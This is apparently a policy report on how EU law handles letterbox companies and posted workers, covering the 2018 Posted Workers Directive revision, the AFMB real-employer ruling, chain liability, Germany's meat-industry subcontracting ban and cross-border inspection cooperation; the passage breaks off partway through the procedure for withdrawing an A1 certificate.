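The Enforcement Directive makes the host state responsible for checking whether a posting is genuine, with help from the home state where necessary. The host state can inspect the workers, but the company's office, accounts and local customers are in the home state, which has less reason to inspect them because the work and any underpayment happen elsewhere. The home state must answer a host state's questions within 25 working days, or within two for urgent checks of a register. *Labour Inspections' strategies and tools used in enforcement of posting* (Ødegård, Alsos and Huseby, 2023) reports that all the inspectorates in a Nordic-Baltic project named confirming a company's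 legal establishment as one of their main problems.

*Better enforcement through improved Nordic-Baltic cooperation* (Alsos, Huseby and Ødegård, 2024) describes a more systematic approach that the same project tried next. Before a visit, inspectors were to ask the company for proof of its office space, its staff numbers and its five largest contracts of the past year. On site, they asked workers where they usually worked, where they had worked before, and what their home address was in the country they had been posted from. Inspectors from six countries tried the questions, mostly on building sites.

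The questions for workers produced the clearest result. In Latvia, a group of workers gave satisfactory answers about pay and hours, but could not give an address in Estonia, where their employer was supposedly based. Most came from Tajikistan and had never been to Estonia. The Estonian inspectorate then confirmed that the company had no workers there. Renting an office in Estonia would not have helped the company, because the workers knew they had never worked from one there.

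Checks on the company were slower and less certain. A Finnish inspector asked an Estonian firm about its activity in both countries and concluded that it was not a posting company, because most of its business was in Finland. Another Finnish inspector decided that workers from a Bulgarian company really were posted, partly because it had administrative staff in Bulgaria, but that information came from the employer and the Bulgarian authorities had not yet replied. A Latvian inspector said answers from other countries often took two months, although an Icelandic inspector got almost immediate replies to five or six requests.

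This was a small trial with no comparison group, and the researchers say they are very uncertain how many violations it uncovered. Most inspectors found the questions useful when they already suspected something, but too slow for routine visits, especially through an interpreter.

Several inspectors also doubted that this check was their job. If workers can show that they get the right pay and hours, a labour inspector has little reason to care whether their employer has a real office in Poland. The tax and social security authorities bear the loss, and inspectors found it hard to interest other agencies. A Danish inspector reported a case to the police, who replied that everything was in order as long as the company appeared in the Danish register of foreign service providers. A Norwegian inspector traced one employer to a mailbox company in Poland with a Norwegian owner. The inspector had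 met the same workers on several building sites that year, each time with a different employer.

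## Rules that follow the place of work and the real employer

An inspector has less reason to care whether a company's Polish office is real if the company owes its workers the same pay either way. EU law has moved in that direction, and since 2020 the pay an employer owes a posted worker has depended mostly on where the work takes place. Social contributions still depend on the employer's country, but the Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that the employer is not always the company that signed the contract.

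### Minimum pay and the Laval case

On pay, the 1996 Posted Workers Directive guaranteed posted workers only the host state's "minimum rates of pay". They had no right to the bonuses and supplements that made up part of a local worker's wage. The minimum could come from a statute or, in construction, from a collective agreement that bound every firm in the industry. If the host state had neither, posted workers had no host-state minimum.

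Germany had that gap until 2014. It had no national minimum wage, and the wage floors in its meat industry did not apply to foreign firms. *International Trade Responses to Labor Market Regulations* (Muñoz, 2023) reports that posted workers in German meat plants earned around €3 an hour, while workers employed by German firms earned €16.20. Posted workers made up about half of the industry's workforce. In 2013, Belgium complained that Germany was gaining an unfair advantage.

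Sweden has no statutory minimum wage either. Its unions negotiate pay with employers and can strike if an employer refuses to sign an agreement. In 2004 a Latvian company, Laval un Partneri, posted builders to renovate a school near Stockholm and paid them much less than Swedish builders earned. The building workers' union asked Laval to sign its collective agreement, which went beyond the hard core and left pay open to negotiation. Laval refused, so the union blockaded the site. The electricians' union joined in, and Laval could no longer work in Sweden.

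The Court of Justice ruled in Laval's favour in December 2007. It held that the host state could not make a foreign firm accept terms beyond the hard core of minimum protections. The judges accepted that a union may take action to stop foreign firms undercutting local workers. But they held that the union could not use a blockade to force Laval into pay talks when the firm had no way to work out beforehand what it would have to pay. The Swedish Labour Court later ordered the unions to pay Laval's bankruptcy estate 550,000 kronor in damages, plus legal costs.

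### The 2018 revision

The Commission proposed a revision in March 2016 (Van Nuffel and Afanasjeva, 2018), and Emmanuel Macron pushed for it after his election as French president in 2017. Member states had to apply the resulting *Directive (EU) 2018/957* (2018) from 30 July 2020.

| | 1996 rules | Since July 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Minimum rates | Every element of pay that host-state law or generally binding agreements make compulsory |
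| Generally binding collective agreements | Compulsory in construction, optional elsewhere | Compulsory in all sectors |
| Long postings | No extra terms | Nearly all host-state employment terms after 12 months, or 18 if the employer gives reasons |
| Agency workers | Host state could require the terms of local agency workers | Host state must require them |
| Housing the employer provides | Not on the list | Any host-state standards apply |
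| Social contributions | Home state, for a limited time | No change |

This covers only compulsory pay, though people often call it "equal pay". If a French builder pays its own staff more than the law and the industry agreement require, a Polish subcontractor on the same site does not have to match it. The difference can be large. Muñoz calculates that in 2018 French workers at firms that bought posted labour earned €21.10 an hour on average, when the French minimum wage was about €10.

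The rule for long postings does not cover supplementary pensions or the making and ending of contracts, so protection against dismissal can still follow home-state law. The host state must extend the limit to 18 months for any employer that submits a reasoned notice. To stop employers from avoiding the limit by swapping crews every eleven months, lawmakers made the time of all workers who replace one another on "the same task at the same place" count together, but the count restarts when a crew moves to a different site.

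The revision also covers what happens to workers when a posting turns out to be a sham, which the Enforcement Directive had addressed only in its preamble. These workers must get the protection of the law that applies to them, and they cannot end up worse off than genuine posted workers. They should therefore keep their right to host-state pay even if their employer is exposed as a letterbox company.

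### Is equal pay protectionism?

Hungary and Poland asked the Court of Justice to annul the new directive. The *Opinion of Advocate General Campos Sánchez-Bordona* (2020) lists their grounds, which included the wrong legal basis, discriminatory or disproportionate restrictions, and a breach of the freedom to provide services. Firms from poorer countries win contracts abroad largely because their labour is cheap. If a Polish builder has to pay French wages in France, French clients have less reason to hire him, and French builders benefit. Lawmakers had also adopted the directive under a treaty power meant to make cross-border services easier.

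The Court rejected both challenges in December 2020. It held that lawmakers who use this power may also protect workers, and may adjust the balance when the market changes, as it did after the EU's eastern enlargement. Foreign firms could still compete on cost, for instance through higher productivity, and the rules on pay applied to their local rivals too.

The evidence is that host-state pay rules reduce trade, though the judges did not have to decide that question. Muñoz compares the rules to a tariff whose proceeds go to posted workers instead of the host state's treasury. The clearest test came when Germany introduced a minimum wage for the meat industry in August 2014 and for everyone in January 2015. Postings to Germany in the newly covered sectors fell by 60% relative to construction, which already had a wage floor. Postings to neighbouring countries did not fall, and the drop in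 Germany was largest for the sending countries with the lowest wages.

The reform should also have raised wages by an average of 40% for the posted workers who still came, and doubled them for those from the poorest countries. Muñoz calculated these figures from average wages in the sending countries, because there were no data on what posted workers in Germany earned. Some of those who stopped coming as posted workers kept their jobs, because Germany's main meat producer began hiring some of its posted workers on German contracts.

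Countries that send workers abroad have a lot to lose. In a companion study, *Trading Non-tradables*, Muñoz (2023) used tax records to follow Portuguese firms that began posting workers abroad. Their sales rose by 56%, profits by 37%, employment by 30% and wages by 14%. They also paid 45% more in social contributions and 35% more in corporate tax, all in Portugal. If the same workers had emigrated, the host state would have collected the taxes.

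The main reply to the protectionism charge is that, in the same study, posted workers earned more abroad only when the host state's minimum wage forced their employer to pay more. Without one, the employer and the client kept the difference. In 2004 the Commission proposed letting service firms work abroad under their home state's rules, but it dropped the idea after protests and the French vote against the EU constitution in 2005. Muñoz estimates that the proposal would have at most doubled postings from Eastern Europe and would have cut posted workers' average pay by 16%.

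Posting can also affect workers in the host state. After the eastern enlargement, employment in the French sectors and provinces most exposed to posting fell by 3% relative to less exposed ones, though local wages did not change. French and Belgian firms that started buying posted labour later cut their own staff by 16%.

Hungary and Poland were right that their firms lose contracts because of pay rules. That argument is much weaker for a letterbox company, which has few customers or staff in its home state and brings it little besides social contributions.

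### What happened after 2020

Muñoz's wage data end in 2020, so they cannot show what the new pay rule achieved. Before the rule, posted workers in France earned 30% less than comparable local workers at the same workplace, and most of those from low-wage countries earned exactly the French minimum wage. By one count in *Trading Non-tradables*, posting grew under the old rules from under 300,000 full-time workers in 2005 to almost two million in 2019, although the same paper also gives a lower figure of 1.1 million a year. Posting continued under the new rules, as the number of A1 certificates for 2024 shows.

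The evidence on the time limit is better. In French records, Muñoz found a cluster of 2017 contracts that ended just before 24 months. Among contracts that started in 2020, most of that cluster had moved to just before 18 months. Muñoz attributes both clusters to social contributions, on the view that the limit for paying them at home had dropped to 18 months. But the 2018 directive left the contribution rules alone, and their limit is still 24 months. Nearly all French employment terms begin to apply at 18 months, so the new cluster more likely reflects employers ending contracts before those terms apply. Under either explanation, few workers are affected, because only about one posting in ten lasts more than a year.

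The European Commission's *Application and implementation of Directive (EU) 2018/957* (2024) found that most governments thought the new pay rule had improved posted workers' rights, based on 14 member states' answers to a questionnaire. No EU-wide inspection data exist to check those answers. Ireland and Portugal had not yet replaced "minimum rates of pay" in their laws.

Employers told the Commission that they struggled to work out which elements of pay were compulsory. Each state must publish its terms on a single official website, but some sites were incomplete or out of date. This is a milder version of the problem in Laval. If the website does not give the terms that apply, the host state must take that into account when it sets a fine, which gives governments a reason to keep the information current.

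The Commission saw no need to amend the directive, and employers' groups welcomed that conclusion in the World Employment Confederation's *Joint Statement on the Report on the application and implementation* (2024). Agence Europe's *Posted workers, European Commission has no plans to overhaul legislation* reports that the Commission did find shortcomings in the rules on agency work and on expenses.

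Expenses become a problem when employers use posting allowances to bring a low home-state salary up to the host state's level. An allowance counts as pay unless it reimburses travel, board or lodging. *Study on the remuneration and payment of 'posting-related' expenses* (Lhernould, 2024) describes a case under the old rules, in which a Hungarian haulier called Rapidsped paid drivers in France a salary of €3.24 an hour. A daily allowance raised this to €10.40, above the French minimum of €9.76, so the pay was lawful. If drivers had to buy their meals out of the allowance, their real pay was less than €10.40.

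Under the revised directive, an allowance counts entirely as reimbursement if neither the contract nor the applicable law specifies which part is pay. That rule favours the worker, but an employer can avoid it by labelling the whole sum as pay. Lhernould looked at eight receiving countries and thought most of them probably took the labels at face value. Whether the employer must reimburse expenses at all also depends on home-state law.

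Employers could still ignore the rules, and a higher legal wage would increase the amount they save by not paying it. *The European Labour Authority in Practice* (Blauberger and Heindlmaier, 2023) cites extensive research showing that employers often violate the rights of workers who move within the EU.

### Separate rules for lorry drivers

A place-of-work rule is hard to apply to someone who crosses three borders in a day, so the 2018 directive left drivers to a later, separate law. Before that law took effect, the Court of Justice considered whether the 1996 rules covered drivers from Germany and Hungary who worked for the Dutch haulage group Van den Bosch. In December 2020 it held that international drivers can be posted workers, as Courthouse News reported.

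The separate law, Directive 2020/1057, has applied since February 2022 and uses a journey's link to the haulier's country to decide whether the driver counts as posted. A Lithuanian driver who takes goods from Vilnius to Rotterdam, or crosses Germany on the way, is not posted and stays on Lithuanian pay. If he then carries a load from Rotterdam to Utrecht, or from Rotterdam to Antwerp, he counts as posted and host-state pay rules apply. A haulier registered in Lithuania that serves only Dutch and Belgian customers therefore gets little benefit from Lithuanian wages, even if its office in Vilnius is convincing. All the countries that challenged the return duty for lorries, except Malta, also challenged these rules, which the Court upheld in October 2024.

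### What stayed with the home state

The 2018 directive did not change the social security rules, so employers could still save some money by posting workers. The comparison with a worker posted from Portugal showed that this remaining saving was small for minimum-wage work in France, but it grows with pay.

A 2010 change in EU rules suggests how much posting depends on differences in social contributions. Temporary work agencies in Luxembourg used to hire people living in France and post them back there, paying Luxembourg's contributions. The new rules made the agencies pay the destination country's contributions for such workers, which raised the rate from 15% to 44%. Muñoz found that the number of agency workers posted abroad fell by 40%, starting in the month after the change, while agency work inside Luxembourg grew. Hauliers were exempt from the new rules for ten years, and their postings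 did not fall.

Some politicians in richer states want to charge all posted workers the host state's contribution rate and let the home state keep the money. Muñoz estimates that this would cut postings from Eastern Europe by 10% to 25% but still raise total contributions. The EU has not adopted the idea, but a court ruling there makes it harder for companies to choose their contribution rate by choosing who signs the contract.

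### AFMB and the real employer

The ruling concerned AFMB, a Cypriot intermediary that took over the employment of drivers for Dutch hauliers. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-610/18 AFMB and Others* (2020), AFMB signed employment contracts with drivers who lived in the Netherlands and agreed to manage the hauliers' lorries for a commission, while the hauliers kept the business risk.

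The drivers worked in several countries, but not mainly in the Netherlands, so their social security depended on where their employer was based. If AFMB was the employer, they belonged to the Cypriot system.

The Dutch Social Insurance Bank, which decides which country's system applies, concluded that the hauliers were the real employers and that the drivers belonged to the Dutch system. AFMB and the drivers challenged this, the drivers perhaps because lower contributions can leave more take-home pay. A worker who would complain to an inspector about unpaid wages may therefore side with the letterbox company in a dispute over contributions.

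The Dutch court asked the Court of Justice who the employer was. The judges held that "employer" must mean the same thing throughout the EU, so no country could apply its own definition. A contract is some evidence of who the employer is, but it is not conclusive. Authorities have to find the company that, in practice, has authority over the driver, bears the cost of his wages, and can dismiss him. This is a control test, which identifies the company that directs and pays for an activity, even if another company is the employer on paper.

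| What the Court looked for | Facts in the case | What a haulier would have to give up to change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Actual authority over the driver | Hauliers chose the drivers before AFMB hired them, and the drivers worked on the hauliers' behalf and at their risk | Choosing and directing the drivers |
| Who bears the wage cost | Hauliers, through the commission they paid to AFMB | Control over labour costs, by buying transport at a fixed price from a firm that carries the risk |
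| Power to dismiss | Hauliers, it seemed, and some had employed the same drivers before | The power to get rid of a driver |

The Court left the final finding to the Dutch judges but said the hauliers appeared to be the employers. It reasoned that if whoever signed the contract counted as the employer, companies could move their workers to another country's system through "purely artificial arrangements", without any worker really using the right to move.

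The last column shows why this test is harder to satisfy through formalities than the list in the Enforcement Directive. A letterbox company can rent an office and hire a clerk. To pass the control test, though, the haulier has to hand over control of its drivers, and a haulier that does that has really outsourced its transport. The evidence is also easier to reach. In the AFMB case, the hauliers, their invoices and the drivers' homes were all in the Netherlands, so the Dutch authorities could look into control without first establishing how much business AFMB did in Cyprus.

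However, the judges did not explain how to apply the test when the three signs point to different companies. Affiliates can divide these powers among themselves, so the same difficulty would arise with groups of AI companies. Vos Transport's Romanian subsidiaries, for example, had real drivers under contract, and the answer there might depend on whether managers in Romania or in the Netherlands gave the orders. The test also only identifies the employer, so if the real employer moves its headquarters to a country with low contributions, the drivers' social security may move there too.

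AFMB is also less useful for workers posted to a single country. For people who work in several countries, the authority where the worker lives makes the first decision, which is why the Dutch authority could act. For single-country postings, the home state decides first, and its A1 certificate binds the host state even if the real employer is clearly a local firm.

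## Liability for the firm at the top, and bans on the structure

The control test in the AFMB case identifies the real employer when the company on the contract is a front. It doesn't help a builder whose employer is a genuine subcontractor that stops paying him and goes bankrupt. Many governments respond with chain liability, which makes a firm higher up the contracting chain pay what the subcontractor owes. Germany went further in one industry and banned companies from subcontracting their core work.

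### Who has to pay under chain liability

Article 12 of the Enforcement Directive sets the EU minimum. In construction, a posted worker must be able to claim unpaid wages from the firm that hired his employer. The claim covers his net pay up to the host state's minimum rates, plus anything the employer owes to industry funds, such as those that pay builders' holiday money.

Article 12 gives workers a claim only against the firm that hired their employer. Suppose a main contractor hires firm B, B hires firm C, and C stops paying its workers. The workers can claim from B, but Article 12 gives them no right against the main contractor. If B is a letterbox company too, their claim is worth very little.

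*Directive 2014/67/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* lets member states extend liability to more industries or to the whole chain. It also lets them excuse a contractor that has met "due diligence obligations", which each state defines, or replace liability with other sanctions against the contractor. Vinković and Konjević (2026), in *Missed Opportunities in EU Labour Law*, call due diligence "the escape system" and argue that the EU rules leave gaps in workers' protection along the chain.

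National laws differ a lot on who pays and what excuses them.

| Law | Who may have to pay | For what | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, law on sham arrangements (2015) | The employer's direct client, then firms further up in turn if the worker cannot collect lower down | The full wage owed | The firm can show it took reasonable steps to prevent underpayment |
| Germany, minimum wage | Any firm up the chain that passed on part of its own contract | The net minimum wage | None |
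| Germany, social contributions in construction | The main contractor | The subcontractor's unpaid contributions | The firm had good reason to believe the subcontractor was paying, for example a certificate |
| Belgium, posted construction workers (2016) | The firm that hired the employer | Unpaid wages | A signed statement from the subcontractor that it pays its workers properly, until the firm learns otherwise |

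The Belgian defence is the easiest to abuse, since a company that plans to underpay its workers will also sign a statement that it pays them. The Dutch defence is harder to meet, because a judge looks afterwards at what the client did. Germany's minimum wage rule allows no defence. This seems harsh on an honest builder who cannot see the payroll of a firm three steps down, but the builder can choose its subcontractors and ask them for a bank guarantee, which the unpaid worker cannot do. A cloud company would probably want something like the Belgian defence if a law made it liable for the AI developers it hosts.

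The EU Court of Justice accepted the German rule in 2004, in Wolff & Müller. A Portuguese bricklayer had worked in Berlin for a Portuguese subcontractor and sued the German main contractor for his unpaid minimum wage. The court held that EU law allowed the claim so long as the rule also protected workers and was proportionate, even if the German parliament had mainly wanted to protect local firms from cheap competition.

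### Whether workers get their money

It is unclear how often workers recover wages this way, because no EU-wide statistics count the claims and a contractor that settles privately leaves no court record. The well-known Flamanville case is discouraging. France's highest court upheld the order against Bouygues, in favour of sixteen Polish workers, nine years after they had left the site.

In the other case, a labourer who worked on the Mall of Berlin, a large shopping centre, sued the owner that had commissioned the building, because his employer had not paid him in full and the general contractor had gone bankrupt. Germany's Federal Labour Court rejected his claim in 2019. It held that the liability applies to a firm that passes on its own contractual duties to others, and the owner had only ordered a building. The Dutch law also covers the business at the top of the chain, so a Dutch court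 could have considered the same claim against the owner.

Liability can also work without lawsuits, by making contractors more careful. The European Parliament's *Addressing subcontracting chains and the role of intermediaries* (2026), a non-binding resolution, argues that liability gives firms a reason to keep their chains short. That is plausible for a builder who has already had to pay a subcontractor's workers as well as his own. But in the German meat industry, where a form of chain liability came into force in 2017, it achieved little where nobody could prove what workers were owed.

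### How the German meat industry ended up with a ban

German meat companies relied on the *Werkvertrag*, a contract under which a subcontractor uses its own staff to complete a piece of work, such as cutting up a set number of pigs. Erol and Schulten (2025) report in *Neue Arbeitswelt in der Fleischindustrie* that these subcontracted workers, mostly from Eastern Europe, often made up more than half of a plant's workforce, and as much as 80% in some.

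The government and the industry tried milder measures first. In 2014 the four largest companies wrote a voluntary code of conduct, which changed little in practice. The government then threatened to cap subcontracted workers at 20% of a plant's workforce. In response, the largest companies pledged in September 2015 to stop using posted workers by mid-2016 and to make subcontractors hire under German law.

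The companies kept the first promise, and even the food workers' union NGG agreed that posting had almost disappeared. Workers gained better cover for sickness and accidents. But the share of workers the signatories employed directly rose only from 44.8% in 2014 to 49.2% in 2017. The companies had stopped using foreign employers but kept subcontracting, so the plants still took no responsibility for about half of the people working in them.

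In 2017 the German parliament made meat companies liable for their subcontractors' unpaid social contributions and required employers to record working hours on the same day. Two years later, inspectors in North Rhine-Westphalia, a centre of the industry, found 8,752 breaches, 5,863 of them of working-time law. Some shifts had lasted more than 16 hours. Before 2021, customs officers, who enforce the minimum wage, often could not prove underpayment because the records of hours were missing or false. Workers rarely helped the officers, because many spoke no German and feared losing their jobs. Workers also need proof of their hours to use a liability law.

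In June 2020, more than 1,500 workers at the Tönnies plant in Rheda-Wiedenbrück tested positive for COVID-19, and other plants also had outbreaks. The companies could not tell the health authorities where the subcontracted workers lived. The federal government had announced plans for a ban in May, and parliament passed the ban in December.

### What the ban covers

Since January 2021, meat companies have had to use their own employees for slaughtering, cutting and processing, rather than subcontractors or self-employed butchers. From April 2021 the law also banned temporary agency workers from this work, since companies could otherwise have switched to them.

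Sommer, Karb and colleagues (2024), in *Die Evaluation nach § 8 des Gesetzes zur Sicherung von Arbeitnehmerrechten*, describe a further rule that a single company must run the whole plant as its only owner. Without this rule, a group could have split one abattoir among several companies, each with its own staff, and carried on much as before. Fines go up to €500,000. The law also requires tamper-proof electronic records of working time, including the time workers spend changing and washing.

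The ban exempts butchers' businesses with fewer than 50 workers, because inspectors had not found similar abuses there. It also does not cover cleaning, logistics or stacking pallets in any plant. Until April 2024, processing plants with a collective agreement could use agency workers for up to 8% of annual working time, on the same terms as their own staff and for no more than four months each.

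The exact scope of the ban is still in dispute. According to Sommer and colleagues, the courts have not settled when a company whose staff do other work, such as packaging, belongs to the meat industry.

Five temporary work agencies and a sausage maker challenged the ban in the Federal Constitutional Court. They argued that it violated their freedom to choose and practise an occupation, and that it singled out their industry when construction, logistics and farming had no such rule. In June 2022 the court dismissed all six complaints as inadmissible because the arguments were not detailed enough. It did not decide whether the ban is constitutional, and another case was pending in March 2025.

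### What changed in the plants

Sommer and colleagues evaluated the law for the German labour ministry. They combined official statistics with 49 company case studies, interviews with 78 stakeholders and 37 workers, and site visits with inspectors. Erol and Schulten studied 14 plants between 2022 and 2025 for the Hans Böckler Foundation, which is close to the trade unions. Of the 85 people they interviewed, 38 sat on works councils, the bodies that German employees elect to represent them. Only seven spoke for companies, and the employers' association did not give them an interview. Erol and Schulten say their sample is not representative. Every plant in it had a works council, and conditions may well be worse in plants without one.

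Their national figures cover the whole industry or large parts of it, so they are less vulnerable to that problem.

| Measure | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Employees of meat plants with 20 or more staff | 128,448 (2020) | 151,507 (2021) |
| Agency workers in meat-processing jobs | 913 (2020) | 224 (2024) |
| Fixed-term contracts as a share of new hires | 42.7% (2020) | 58.8% (2023) |
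| Full-time employees on low pay | 50.6% (2020) | 46.5% (2022) |
| Foreign full-time employees on low pay | 63.0% (2020) | 55.1% (2022) |
| Industry turnover | €44.4 billion (2020) | €49.9 billion (2023) |

The ban's clearest success was in moving workers into direct employment. Meat companies hired almost all of the outside workers in their core business, and the number of employees rose by 18% in one year. Sommer and colleagues found no attempts to get round the ban in the companies they studied.

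But the new employees often kept their old terms. In just under half of the 14 plants, workers who came from subcontractors had worse contracts than the original staff, such as 24 days of holiday instead of 30 or a 48-hour week instead of 40. One company closed and reopened under a new name, which got it out of its collective agreement.

Companies also turned to fixed-term contracts for flexibility. The share of their new hires on these contracts jumped, while the share across the economy fell from 40.1% to 37.1%. Fixed-term workers are easier to let go, but they are still on the plant's payroll, so an inspector knows whom to fine if they are underpaid.

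Many of the subcontractors' old bosses stayed on as paid "consultants" who recruited workers, interpreted for them and dealt with the authorities. In one case the meat company took over its subcontractors and promoted their bosses to senior posts, while the bosses' spouses ran the office that still brought in workers from Eastern Europe. Plants have since stopped using some of these consultants, but most of the plants Erol and Schulten studied still used former subcontractors to recruit workers.

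**Hours and pay.** Before the ban, people commonly worked 200 to 220 hours a month. Very long hours ended in all 14 plants, and Sommer and colleagues found that companies now generally keep to the legal limits. But the share of customs checks that led to minimum wage proceedings rose from 8.8% in 2020 to 11.4% in 2022. The evaluators think inspectors found more breaches because they now had reliable records. This fits reports from advice centres that cases had become milder and less frequent.

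Wages remain low. The median full-time employee earned €2,482 a month before tax in 2022, about a third less than in the economy as a whole. The fall in low pay was not due to the ban alone, because Germany also raised its minimum wage from €9.82 to €12 an hour during 2022.

The large companies took over much of the workers' housing. Tönnies reports that it has about 4,800 places, enough for 30% of its workforce, with at most two beds to a room. Five of the 14 plants offered no housing, and at three of those the former subcontractors were still the landlords.

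Workplace accidents fell too. In 2018 the insurer recorded 92.8 accidents per 1,000 full-time workers in the category that included subcontractors' staff, against 49.7 in ordinary meat processing. Even after the subcontracted workers moved into the ordinary category, its rate was 49.0 in 2023. The real improvement is probably larger, because subcontractors had not reported every accident.

**Moving production abroad.** Companies had warned of much higher costs, and abattoirs can in principle move across a border, but there is no sign that many did. Turnover dipped in 2021 and then recovered, partly because prices rose. Pork exports fell, but Erol and Schulten attribute this mainly to China, which stopped importing German pork after African swine fever reached Germany. Staff costs in the German industry averaged about €33,000 per employee in 2022, against €69,000 in Denmark and €55,000 in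 the Netherlands, so labour was more expensive in the obvious places to move to. A similar ban might push production abroad in an industry with cheaper neighbouring countries.

The largest plants now have a bigger share of the industry's workers and turnover, which worries medium-sized firms. Part of that increase comes from reclassification, since a plant with 300 employees and 400 subcontracted workers used to count as medium-sized and now counts as large.

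The evaluators, Sommer and colleagues, recommended making the exemption for agency work permanent, because small processors needed it for seasonal peaks and its conditions protected the workers. The union NGG replied that hardly anyone had used it, and the government let it lapse. Some plants have since struggled to cover for sick staff. But managers Erol and Schulten interviewed had no complaints about the ban on subcontracting, and some wanted it extended to other low-wage industries, which compete with them for workers.

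### The argument over an EU-wide limit

The German result gave trade unions a strong example, and they want EU law to limit subcontracting. ETF (2026), with the European construction and food unions, called for a directive on subcontracting and labour intermediaries. ETUC, in *Quality Jobs Act must tackle abuse in subcontracting and labour intermediation*, asked the European Commission to include binding rules in a planned law on job quality. In an earlier European Parliament debate, reported in Agence Europe's *Exploitation of workers MEPs concerned about abuses of subcontracting*, the Belgian Socialist Estelle Ceulemans proposed a maximum of "two or three players" per subcontracting chain.

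The Commission has been sympathetic to limits but has not proposed one itself. Byggföretagen's *Can the EU restrict subcontracting* (2025), a legal paper from Sweden's construction employers, acknowledges that a Commission report of April 2024 backed national laws that limit the number of subcontracting levels or extend liability to the full chain.

In February 2026 Parliament passed its resolution by 332 votes to 209, with 33 abstentions. It supports joint liability as a principle and "encourages" direct employment in high-risk sectors where this is justified and proportionate. It also asks the Commission to clarify what national governments may do. In the largest group, the centre-right European People's Party, 84 members voted in favour, 39 voted against and 21 abstained, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Addressing subcontracting chains and the role of intermediaries*.

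Members of the European Parliament voted overwhelmingly against the paragraphs that asked for a legislative framework on subcontracting, so unions overstated the result when they described the vote as a call for EU legislation. Agence Europe's *European Parliament wants European strategy, not ‘framework’, on subcontracting* (2026) corrected the news service's first report after employers' representatives pointed out the mistake. Greens/EFA complained in *Subcontracting* that "right-wing political games" had weakened the demands for strict limits and broader liability.

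The case against a general limit is partly practical. Subcontracting gives small firms a way into large projects, and gives large firms access to skills they need only occasionally. The resolution accepts both points and says low-risk sectors do not need limits. A cap can also exclude the wrong firms. A lift installer at the fourth level of a chain may pay its staff well, while an agency at the second level underpays all of its workers.

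The other obstacle is case law. A national rule that makes it harder for foreign firms to offer services must be proportionate, meaning it must suit its purpose and go no further than necessary. Three rulings show how the Court of Justice applies this test.

- In the Borta case (2017), it rejected a Lithuanian law under which the winner of a public contract had to do the main works itself, whatever the contract.
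- In Čepelnik (2018), it rejected an Austrian rule that let authorities order a client to stop paying a foreign builder and deposit the money as security for a possible fine.
- In Vitali (2019), it rejected an Italian law that capped subcontracting at 30% of any public contract. The judges accepted that keeping out organised crime was a good reason for limits, but not for one that ignored the sector, the type of work and the identity of the subcontractor.

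A rule of "two or three players" for every industry would have the same weakness as the Italian cap if a single country adopted it. The EU's own lawmakers have more freedom, as the failed Hungarian and Polish challenges to the 2018 posting reform showed. But the Court annulled the return duty for lorries because lawmakers had too little evidence for it.

The German ban is easier to defend because it covers three kinds of work in one industry, exempts small butchers, and came after a voluntary code, a public pledge and a liability law had failed. Few other industries have such a record, so a government that wanted to copy the ban in parcel delivery, for example, would first have to show why milder measures would not work there.

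## Inspections, shared records and fines across borders

Equal pay and chain liability only help a worker if somebody can prove what he earned and how many hours he worked, and even the German ban needs inspectors. When a worker is posted abroad, the evidence is split between the host state and the home state. The fourth response to letterbox companies is therefore to help authorities enforce existing rules.

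### Posting declarations

The Enforcement Directive lets a host state require foreign employers to declare their posted workers before the work starts. Belgium's online register is called Limosa, and France's is called SIPSI. Inspectors can use the declarations to see which workers to expect on a site and who employs them. A missing declaration is also an easy breach to prove. But inspectors still have to visit sites to check that the declarations are accurate. In 2014, they found 30 people on a site at the port of Antwerp where Limosa listed more than 60.

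Each country designs its own form, and employers complain about the paperwork. IRU (2026), the international road transport organisation, argues that the recurring burden falls hardest on small and medium-sized firms, which include most hauliers. BusinessEurope (2026), the main European employers' federation, wants a single digital process for declarations, A1 certificates and other social security documents.

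EU lawmakers have answered part of this complaint. On 19 November 2026 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, gave final approval to a regulation on electronic declarations, as announced in *Internal market for services* (2026). The European Commission will build a multilingual website with one standard form, where employers can also upload supporting documents and workers can get copies of their own declarations. The regulation takes effect three months after publication, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU platform poised to streamline cross-border worker compliance* (2026).

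Countries can choose whether to use the website, but one that joins must use it instead of its national system and cannot ask employers for more data than the standard form contains, according to the Council of the EU's *Council and Parliament agree on digital declaration system for posted workers* (2026). The Commission estimates that the form will cut the time employers spend on declarations by 73%. It expects employers' costs to fall by 58% if only some countries join, and by 81% if all 27 do. The European Parliament wanted the Commission to consider making the website compulsory later, but governments expressed "strong opposition", according to a Council of the EU negotiating paper.

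Trade unions object mainly to the limit on what countries can ask. ETUC warned in *EU must not stop member states protecting posted workers* that inspectors would lose information they need for cross-checking. ETUC supports digital tools in principle, but told EU ambassadors in December 2025 that this one would "only be as strong as the data on which it relies".

The final deal met one union objection. ETUC had complained in March 2025 that the Commission alone would write the form, but Parliament and the Council settled the list of questions themselves. Because use of the form is voluntary, countries with demanding systems can also keep them by staying out. But those countries receive many posted workers, so employers may save the least where they have the most forms to fill in.

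### Asking the home state

An inspector who doubts a declaration can question the home state's authorities through the Internal Market Information System (IMI), an EU network with standard questions in every official language. *Case studies on cross-border cooperation* (Mineva and Horodnic, 2018) follows requests from Belgium to Romania. In 2017 the Romanian labour inspectorate received 333 requests about posting, including 89 each from Belgium and France, and sent only 10 requests of its own.

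Four inspectors in Bucharest handled all the requests. They could answer some from a database of employment contracts, but about 90% of the Belgian requests required a visit to the employer. Those visits could take one to four weeks, and other agencies had 30 days to supply tax or pension data. Romania sensibly counted visits made for foreign authorities towards each inspector's monthly target of 12. Otherwise, inspectors would have had little reason to spend a week on a problem at a Belgian building site.

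A request can involve a lot of work, as in one Belgian case. A builders' federation and a safety institute raised concerns about a site in Limburg, where two inspectors found five Romanian workers in April 2015. The inspectors returned with a translator in August, found eight workers, and concluded that they were earning about €7 an hour, far below the Belgian minimum for construction. They told the Romanian contractor to pay the difference and warned its Belgian client that it would be liable for future wages.

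Clients usually remove a subcontractor after such a warning, but this client kept it on. The Romanian authorities' answers helped the inspectors document the underpayment. Neither the contractor nor the client paid, and the case was in court by early 2018. The two inspectors had spent about 255 hours on it, or roughly 32 hours for each of the eight workers.

### Withdrawing a certificate

Social security contributions are harder to recover than wages, because the host state must accept a worker's A1 certificate until the home state withdraws it. Nicolas Rennuy, a lawyer at York, describes the procedure in *Posting of Workers* (2020).

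1. The host state's social security institution sends its doubts to the institution that issued the certificate.
2. The issuer must reconsider its decision and withdraw the certificate if necessary.
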